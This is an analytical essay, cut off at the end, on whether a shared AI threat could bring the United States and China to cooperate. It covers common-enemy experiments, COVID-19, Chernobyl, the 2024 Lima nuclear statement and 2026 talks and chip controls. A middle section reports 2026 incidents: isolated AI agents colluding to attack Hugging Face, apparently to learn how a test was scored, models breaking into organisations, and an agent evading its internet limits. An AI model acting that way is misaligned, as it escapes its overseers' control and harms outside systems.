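Most of these experiments grouped strangers who had no history with one another. Real hostility can reverse the effect of a common enemy. Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, asked 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats to read one of three articles. One described Iran, Russia and China conspiring against the United States, one was about the Fourth of July, and one was about ancient drawings. Participants then estimated what share of recent immigrants had been to college, saw an estimate supposedly from a supporter of the other party, and could revise their own. They earned more for accurate estimates.

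Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less towards the "Democrat's" position than those who had read about the drawings. Reading about the enemy made them feel more American but no closer to Democrats. Democrats' behaviour did not change significantly. The American killing of the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani in January 2020, during the study, made Republicans even less willing to learn from the other side. The test measured how people take advice about immigration, which is quite different from arms control, but it shows that a common enemy can strengthen one side's identity without widening it to include the other.

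*Facing Common Threats in a Polarized Environment* reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which a common threat can deepen divisions between groups that were already far apart. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) likewise argues that existing relations determine whether a common threat helps or hinders cooperation.

Surveys taken during the COVID-19 pandemic gave similar results. In Israel, *Public Preferences for Intergroup Assistance in Conflicts Facing Joint External Threats* (2024) found that people who felt more threatened by the virus were barely more willing to help or cooperate with the Palestinians. Political ideology mattered much more. In South Korea, *The Dual Effect of COVID-19 on Intergroup Conflict in the Korean Peninsula* found that people feared North Korea more after the outbreak and supported harsher policies towards it, but also felt more empathy for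 North Koreans and were more willing to work with them. Results were more positive among countries already on good terms. In nine European Union members, Aksoy, Cabrales and colleagues found in *Calamities, Common Interests, Shared Identity* that prompting people to think about COVID-19 made them more generous to citizens of other member states.

How people understand a common threat also affects whether they cooperate. *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with 840 participants on war, air pollution and climate change. Describing the crisis as a threat to resources made groups less cooperative, while describing it as a threat to safety made them more so. An earlier paper by the same group, *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?*, found that pandemics and earthquakes encouraged cooperation between groups mainly when resources did not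 seem scarce. American and Chinese leaders usually discuss AI alongside chips, electricity and rare-earth metals, all of which they consider scarce.

### COVID-19 between Washington and Beijing

The Covid-19 pandemic was the nearest thing to a real test of the two governments, and at first they cooperated. In January 2020 they signed a trade deal, and Trump publicly thanked Xi for his efforts to contain the virus. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence that month, which let American companies start designing vaccines within days. In February the United States helped deliver almost 18 tons of donated masks and other supplies to China.

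By March the two countries were blaming each other. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". Trump and Xi promised to cooperate in a phone call at the end of the month, but in May Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, which he said China controlled. In July American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who had allegedly probed the networks of companies working on vaccines, and Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. A year later Beijing rejected a World Health Organization plan for a further study of the virus's origins, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

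Covid-19 killed people in both countries and at first shrank both economies, so the danger was plainly shared. But the question of who had caused it made openness risky for Beijing and accusations useful in Washington, where Trump was running for re-election. Masks, ventilators and later vaccines were scarce, and each government wanted credit for supplying them. Even sharing the genetic sequence was awkward for China. The day after a Shanghai laboratory released it, local authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification".

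Foreign criticism probably made matters worse. Zhai (2022), in *Outgroup threat, ideology, and favorable evaluations of the government's responses to COVID‑19*, found in an experiment that American criticism of China's COVID‑19 response led Chinese citizens to rate their government's response more favourably. This is Simmel's effect, and it gives Beijing little reason to admit a mistake under American pressure. Hard times may also make rivals more aggressive. In a laboratory game by Villeval and co-authors, players were most likely to challenge a rival when their economic prospects were declining.

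The two countries had cooperated on disease before. In 2014 both sent health workers to West Africa to fight Ebola, and their experts worked together there. Ebola had started in neither country, and neither wanted to sell anything that depended on it. Relations were also better in 2014, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the disease.

### What Chernobyl and Bhopal changed

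Some people expect an AI accident to bring about the cooperation that warnings have not. Jeffrey Ding told *The Economist* (*America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*) that history suggests you only see "real momentum after a tragic accident", and cited Bhopal and Chernobyl.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. But that August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unexpectedly frank account of the accident. In September, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others, and the other helps them request assistance. The notification convention took effect within a month.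 In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cooperate on the safety of civilian reactors.

Those agreements were about as separate from the rivalry as agreements between rivals can be. Reporting an accident weakened neither superpower's military, and the notification duty did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments could report if they chose. The stricter Convention on Nuclear Safety came only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl had changed his view of nuclear war, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. But he had been seeking arms cuts before the accident, so Chernobyl may only have strengthened his resolve.

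The Bhopal disaster led to less international action. Governments mostly acted at home, where they did not need a rival's consent. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In 1986 India passed an environmental law, and the United States required companies to tell local communities about dangerous chemicals. The chemical industry adopted a voluntary safety code. An international convention on major industrial accidents came only in 1993, and few countries have ratified it.

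Accidents of this kind also leave survivors who can learn from them. If an AI system escaped control and could not be stopped, governments might have no chance to meet afterward, as they did in Vienna. An AI accident could lead to cooperation only if it frightened both governments but could still be contained.

### How AI fits the conditions

The experiments and emergencies suggest that a common threat most helps rivals cooperate when the harm is severe and certain, neither rival caused it, and the remedy burdens both about equally. Loss of control of AI fits these conditions poorly, except for severity, which experts dispute, and nobody can say which model would be the dangerous one.

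The rivals are also creating the threat themselves. Psychologists distinguish threats from outside a group, which tend to increase trust and solidarity, from threats within it, which tend to undermine them, according to a Social Science Space piece about the pandemic. Even if Americans and Chinese thought of themselves as one group facing AI, the threat would come from within that group. Each government would have reason to watch the other's laboratories as well as its own, and after an accident they would probably argue about blame, as they did over COVID-19.

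The remedy also burdens the two countries unequally, whereas neither group at Sherif's camp gave anything up by repairing the water supply. But a government also has its own reasons to prevent accidents, as Moscow did after Chernobyl, which harmed the Soviet Union more than any other country.

Misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals is closer to the alien invasion, because they are outside both governments, they choose the weakest target, and neither country wants them to succeed. Sullivan's list of shared dangers begins with such groups and includes drones that can strike with little warning and disinformation that destabilises governments. The last is a doubtful example, since Beijing and Washington disagree about what counts as disinformation.

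After the attacks of September 2001, a common enemy improved relations between the United States and China for a few years without changing what either side wanted. Five months earlier, an American spy plane had collided with a Chinese fighter, and China had held the crew for 11 days. After the attacks, Beijing backed American resolutions at the United Nations and shared some intelligence. In 2002 Washington added to one of its terrorism lists a Uyghur group that China blamed for violence. But the two governments never agreed on who was a terrorist, and the United States removed the group from the list in 2020, while accusing China of persecuting Uyghurs.

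Measures to prevent misuse of AI would also affect the two countries unequally. American officials see openly released Chinese models as a particular risk, but a ban on open release would mainly affect Chinese developers. Stricter testing of closed models would mainly affect American companies, so a deal would probably need some of both.

### The 2026 incidents and the alarm over Mythos

Evidence of a shared danger became more concrete in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, several times got into outside systems without permission. The most serious case was in July, during OpenAI's tests of its agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to work out that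 its own agents were responsible. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test was scored.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had misconfigured. In September OpenAI suspended further training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access.

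These incidents meet part of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their developers' intentions and the developers did not always notice in time. But the companies stopped the agents, and the damage was much smaller than Chernobyl's. The incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of current systems for days, though they provide little evidence about whether a future system could escape permanently.

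American officials treated the accidents largely as a problem with particular companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. All the agents belonged to American companies, so Beijing was in something like Washington's position in early 2020. It could either offer cooperation or use the accidents as an argument against its rival. In late September Washington announced that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

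The alarm over Mythos earlier in the year shows how differently people in Washington and Beijing can interpret the same evidence. According to *The Economist*, the model's skill at finding software flaws led the Trump administration to consider government vetting of new models. Chinese state media were sceptical at first and later described its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". Some Chinese commentators saw the warnings as a way for American laboratories to control the technology. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, suggested that China's stated concerns about AI safety were a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. American sceptics could also cite DeepSeek's v4 model as evidence that Chinese companies cared less about safety, because its accompanying documents left out safeguards common in American laboratories.

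Mythos was a weak example of a common threat, because a Chinese bank that feared the model also had reason to want one like it. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, made a stronger argument for cooperation at an event in the US Capitol in April, when he said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Baidu and other Chinese companies already use open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate, so a serious flaw in it could expose both countries at once.

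### What the public and experts tell pollsters

In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China in technology. Given a choice, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. But roughly four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

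A stricter question produced a similar majority that autumn. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and its question combined two different positions. Neither poll asked whether the United States should hold back if China did not. Since most Americans want both safety rules and a lead in AI, their answer might depend heavily on what they were told about China's behaviour.

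Americans who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public is, but many of them also want regulation. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024. In the results, published in April 2025, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

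People in China appear to be much less worried. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed 5,000 people in five countries in late 2025 and found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against 32% of Americans. Online samples in China overrepresent educated people in cities, and respondents may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes. People can also trust AI products and still want limits on the most dangerous models. Few published polls cover Chinese public opinion on a joint limit with the United States. Most evidence on Chinese experts comes from public statements and from unofficial meetings, which people who favour cooperation are more likely to attend.

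## The diplomatic record: the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The promise seemed to require neither country to give anything up. If concern about the balance of capabilities were the only obstacle to agreement, the two governments should have settled it quickly, but they took more than a year.

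### A promise that others would not copy

The United States first made the promise alone. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, said a person would stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment.

The Biden administration then tried to get other countries to follow. In February 2023 it put the commitment into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI. In June, Sullivan suggested that the five long-established nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) adopt it together. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, the aim was a global accord that AI could never authorise a nuclear strike without a human involved in the decision. The article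 added that a government might hesitate because its computers could still strike back if a surprise attack killed its leaders.

China turned the offer down. An embassy spokesman said in Semafor's *China rejects nuclear talks* that China's arsenal was "far from being on par" with those of the United States and Russia, so the time was not ripe for it to join arms control negotiations. Russia dismissed the speech too. The spokesman was refusing arms control in general, and Sullivan had made that easy by combining human control with larger demands. Breaking Defense quoted him listing it alongside openness about nuclear doctrine and budgets, which China has long avoided. Human control alone would have required almost no concession from China.

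In November 2023 the United States removed the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that many governments had welcomed the clause but that the subject needed much more discussion. She did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise sign. She did not name the states that objected. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* inferred that China was not the only objector.

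Biden and Xi met that same week at Woodside, California. The South China Morning Post had reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former White House staff member, thought the nuclear part was the easiest to agree on. "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree," he said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). But the presidents agreed only that their experts would discuss AI risk and safety. They set up no formal talks on nuclear command, leaving Sullivan to pursue the matter with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

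### The Geneva talks

The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The White House listed no defence officials on either side. China-US Focus later suggested that defence departments might join future rounds.

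The Commerce Department runs the chip controls, but an American official said before the talks that technology protection was "not up for negotiation" (South China Morning Post, 2024). A second official said the United States would be more credible with the rest of the world if others saw it taking China seriously on safety. Washington therefore had both a competitive reason and a safety reason to hold the talks.

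Afterwards the two governments gave different accounts. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the meeting more favorably but cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

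In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended the talks said the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly moved on to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Americans took the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

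The four participants' published account shows that Chinese officials complained about the chip controls and preferred to talk about them, but not that China made cooperation on safety conditional on lifting them. A government might complain about the controls without setting such a condition. The officials who have criticised China's conduct by name are all American, and they have a reason to blame Beijing for a meeting that achieved little. But the Chinese foreign ministry's own statement confirms that the controls were a main theme.

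Six months later China agreed to the nuclear statement, although the controls were still in place and, as Sullivan said in Lima, Biden's team was urging Trump's to keep them. This also counts against the idea that Beijing made all cooperation strictly conditional on lifting the controls, though it may have tied broader cooperation on safety to them.

American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegation was sincere in calling loss of control an academic concern. Sullivan thinks it largely was, because Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was close. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in such systems or unaware of their dangers, since Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Both could be right if Chinese engineers understood the risk but the delegates,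 who came mostly from ministries for foreign policy, industry and regulation, did not treat it as urgent.

The talks had little to do with the nuclear statement. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the talks were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions. Sullivan says the two sides at least identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

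### What the two governments published

Biden and Xi did not sign a joint document in Lima, and each government issued its own account. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts on the same day, first a formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and then a longer overview by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

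| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical, but with "stressed" in place of "affirmed" | Identical to the American readout |
| AI safety | They affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve safety | No mention of risks or safety, only of cooperation and "AI for good for all" | They affirmed the need to "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
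| Military AI | They stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | They stressed the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The nuclear sentence is almost identical in all three versions, so the negotiators had probably agreed on its exact wording. Beijing left the wider points on AI safety and military AI out of its main readout, evidently because they were less important to it or less welcome. That readout included the nuclear sentence, but at the end of the main body. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* took this placement as a possible sign of Chinese reluctance, though the position of a sentence is weak evidence.

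China used the word "responsible" in the spokesperson's overview, although Tong Zhao had said a year earlier that China often refused to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considered the term politically charged.

### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, while the 2022 American commitment also covers the steps that inform and carry out that decision. The Lima wording would permit an AI system that helped detect an attack, judged whether it was real or recommended a response, as long as a person gave the order.

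In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 100,000. Even with a system this accurate, there is only about a 9% chance that an attack is under way when the alarm sounds, because real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. A leader with ten minutes to decide, and a system that has never been wrong before, could easily believe the alarm and order a strike, so a machine's error could cause a launch even though a person made the decision.

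The sentence is also vague about when a person must decide. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed its leadership, although by most accounts officers were still involved. A leader who switched on a fully automatic version before an attack might claim to have already made the decision.

The statement covers conventional weapons only in its general line about prudence, so it does not include the ban on AI in drones that the press had predicted in 2023. The two armed forces could still use AI to choose targets for conventional missiles, including radars and command posts that also serve the other side's nuclear forces.

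The two governments also did not agree on any means of verification. Outsiders cannot tell whether a launch procedure depends on a person or a program, and an American inspector who examined China's nuclear command system closely enough to find out would learn how to disable it. The problem Coe and Vaynman identify with inspections would be about as severe here as anywhere.

Filling these gaps would have required the two governments to give up more than the original sentence did. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported that the Pentagon expected China to hold many of its nuclear weapons at higher readiness by 2030. A force that must react quickly depends more on early warning, so a rule about AI in warning systems could limit something China was building.

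### Why a cheap promise took more than a year

Participants most often cite distrust of American motives as the explanation. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative that would limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, because Washington had been pressing for years for talks on China's growing arsenal, and a discussion of how China controls its weapons might have led to one about how many it has. In 2024 China had about 500 operational warheads, by an American estimate published the year before, while the United States had 1,770 deployed.

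In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan tried to separate arms control, which is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The two were not always kept separate. The two governments resumed official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

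Russia opposed similar wording, which made agreement more awkward for China because a deal with the United States would separate it from Russia. This account comes mainly from Sullivan, and the Chinese government has not confirmed it. It is plausible because Russia had become China's most important partner against American pressure. But as far as is known, Russia still opposed the wording in November 2024, so its opposition could explain a delay but not why China finally agreed.

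Lawfare proposed another cause, reactive devaluation, which is the tendency to think less of an offer because it comes from an adversary. In the 1980s the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked passers-by in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. About 90% considered it fair or favourable to the United States when told it was Reagan's, but only 44% when told it was Gorbachev's.

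Findings about passers-by may not apply to treaty negotiators, and discounting a rival's offer is sometimes reasonable. The side that drafts a proposal usually understands its consequences better, so its enthusiasm is a reason for caution. Suppose the nuclear statement is worth 1 to China if it is what it seems and −4 if it is a trap. A Chinese official who puts the chance of a trap at 30% values the statement at −0.5 and refuses. At 15%, the value is 0.25 and the official accepts. The break-even point is 20%. A year of private conversations between Sullivan and Wang could have lowered the official's estimate enough to change the decision without either government conceding anything.

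Lawfare added that the earlier American promise may have made the proposal less attractive. Unilateral promises are supposed to build trust, but because the United States was already bound by its own policy, a joint statement would require a new commitment only from China.

China's objection may also have depended partly on who else was signing. In September 2024, two months before Lima, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. In Lima it accepted much the same principle in a statement by two presidents meeting as equals, which fits its dislike of signing rules written by other countries. When a reporter there asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan declined to explain it on China's behalf. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement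 today."

The American election may have helped produce the statement. Trump had won 11 days earlier, and Xi used the meeting to say that China was ready to work with the new administration. A small agreement with the outgoing president was an easy way to look reasonable to the next one. No published document shows that Xi thought of it this way.

### Whether a risk can be isolated, or only a free promise

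Sullivan presented the statement as proof that the two countries could manage a shared danger "even with competition". The meeting supports his claim. Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks and support for Russia's arms industry. Xi attacked US chip controls in his opening remarks and listed four red lines, including Taiwan and China's right to develop. The two presidents settled none of these disputes but still agreed on the nuclear statement. In early December Washington tightened its chip controls again and China banned exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics, but neither government withdrew the statement.

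A sceptic would say that the United States and China agreed only because nothing was at stake. Sullivan told reporters that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw the danger in two nuclear powers being unable to agree on "basically anything" about nuclear weapons or AI. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) notes that the Biden administration had also issued a memorandum in October 2024 that forbade using AI to bypass existing launch procedures. The Lima statement committed the United States to nothing beyond that, and China has given no sign of having wanted to automate its launches.

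The sceptics are mostly right about the content. The measure was about as separable in effect as anyone could design, so we can infer little from it about a cap on training runs or a delay in releasing a model. But their reading doesn't explain why the statement took so long. If governments readily made promises that required no concessions, Biden and Xi would have made this one at Woodside. China also had to break with Russia and give up some of its resistance to discussing nuclear policy at all. So although the measure was almost perfectly separable in effect, it was only barely separable in politics.

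The two governments also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, which allows a rough comparison. They produced no joint measure on loss of control or misuse, where a serious agreement might have constrained companies or raised the question of chips. They did agree on nuclear launch, where an agreement would constrain nobody. How much an agreement would constrain is the obvious difference, but presidents took part in the nuclear statement and middle-ranking officials in the Geneva talks, and the nuclear statement followed a year of quiet negotiation.

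RSIS (2024), from a school of international studies in Singapore, argued after the Geneva talks that the two countries cannot completely separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship, and expected chip controls to remain a source of friction. Although Center is critical of Chinese conduct, he thinks a small part of the AI agenda could be handled separately where narrow national security risks are at stake. He would also want a way to "test, press and verify" China on any agreement, a standard the Lima statement would not meet.

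### After January 2025

In Lima, Sullivan said he had received no assurances that Trump would carry the agreement forward. During the transition he urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue on AI, but he found them not particularly interested and much more inclined to leave the technology alone. The experts who met in Geneva never held a second round of talks. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) described a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety.

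The statement had no expiry date and no body to oversee it, so it never formally ended. Neither government disowned it. It had the advantage that both could keep honouring it without doing anything, but neither built on it. The follow-up work Sullivan had hoped for on nuclear risk and AI safety did not take place.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Early that year, the United States sent Russia, China and the other established nuclear powers proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China still refused to discuss the size of its arsenal.

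Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged the two presidents to reaffirm the Lima statement and go beyond it. It suggested that they discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis and how people might misjudge an AI system's output, a gap in the 2024 wording. Trump and Xi did not reach a broader understanding on human control until November 2026. By then the governments were talking about AI again, but American officials said alarm over Anthropic's Mythos had brought them back to the subject.

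## The diplomatic record: AI talks and chip controls in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold regular talks about it and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed that a person must be involved in any major military decision. But the United States kept restricting the chips China can use to build AI, and its latest restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day of the third meeting.

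### From Beijing to Washington

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the presidents had agreed at the first summit, in Beijing in May, to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He said the two countries needed to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

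The talks took four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Chinese commentators distrusted the invitation, according to Asia Times (2026). They said that the United States wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls on China anyway, which it did.

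On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York, mainly to discuss trade. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in only one sentence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In Geneva in 2024, White House and State Department officials had led the American side. Trade negotiators have easier access to their presidents, but they can also more easily swap a safety measure for a tariff cut.

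Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. According to the headline of The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026), he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's account of the meeting, the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

The two governments then published almost the same text. The White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council announced both the channel and the talks but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both leaders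 had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still said "AI".

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported.

### What the incident channel can do

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers, a stolen model, or a military system that malfunctions near the other side's forces. A government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

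The channel may also help one country more than the other. Suppose a warning harms the sender by 2 units, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and benefits the receiver by 10. If each country has an even chance of a serious incident in a given year, each expects to lose 1 and gain 5, for a net gain of 4. But the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 all belonged to American companies. If the American chance of an incident is 80% and the Chinese chance is 20%, the United States has a net gain of 0.4 and China 7.6. Under Grieco's formula, the United States would then refuse the channel even if it cared very little about the gap, with k, the weight it gives the gap, only slightly above about 0.06.

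But the sender also benefits if a warning stops its rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. If that benefit is worth 5, the American gain rises to 4.4 and the Chinese gain to 8.6, and the United States refuses only if k is above about 1. On 10 November, Bessent gave roughly this reason for the dialogue, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) is about his speech.

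A channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary shortly after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither has said whether that work will include AI.

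### The understanding on military decisions

In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. Testing before release bears more directly on the risk of losing control of AI than anything the two governments had agreed on before. It is unclear whether officials exchanged anything in Shenzhen, or whether the presidents' meeting counted as the promised November session of the dialogue.

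Bessent made the military understanding public on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the summit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that people must always "be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and had ruled out letting it act on its own in "major military actions".

These two phrases describe different rules. Suppose a commander orders an attack on an enemy fleet and releases 200 drones, which choose their own targets for the next six hours. The attack satisfies the second rule because a person was involved in the major action, but it violates the first because no person was involved in the drones' individual decisions.

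A rule based on the first phrase would change what armies do, since the Pentagon's rules allow some weapons to attack without a person's approval, but a rule based on the second would change very little, because no government is known to want a machine that starts major operations by itself. Later in the same interview, Bessent said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which suggests he meant the second, weaker rule.

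The word "involved" is also weaker than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which called for human *control* over decisions to use nuclear weapons. An officer who presses a button when a program tells him to is involved in the decision but may not control it. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker standard for the human role.

The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's version. According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz), it said the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it named no limits on military systems.

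| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | Agreed, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Agreed, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in any major operation, according to Bessent | No specific limit |
| Joint rules (November) | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | More communication and coordination on safety, with AI always under human control |

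The September announcements match closely enough that negotiators must have agreed on a text, but there is apparently no shared text for the military understanding. Bessent was in the room, but he called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements and had a reason to describe it generously. Xi may have said something general about human control that the Americans took to include weapons. He may also have accepted the military point in conversation and then left it out of the Chinese account, as Beijing left military AI out of its main readout in 2024. The White House had already reported that Xi accepted the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese announcement did not use.

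By 19 November the United States had not published any account of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House did not answer a reporter's request for comment on the understanding (Frudd, 2026). On 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. As of early December, it has no known definitions, means of checking compliance or published wording.

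Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. He announced them at a press conference on 20 November and joked that super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiators would draft them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The chip controls

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly, mostly to close gaps that companies had found. The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with each other. Nvidia responded with a version for China that was just as fast but had slower links. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed and based the limits on processing power.

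| Date | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
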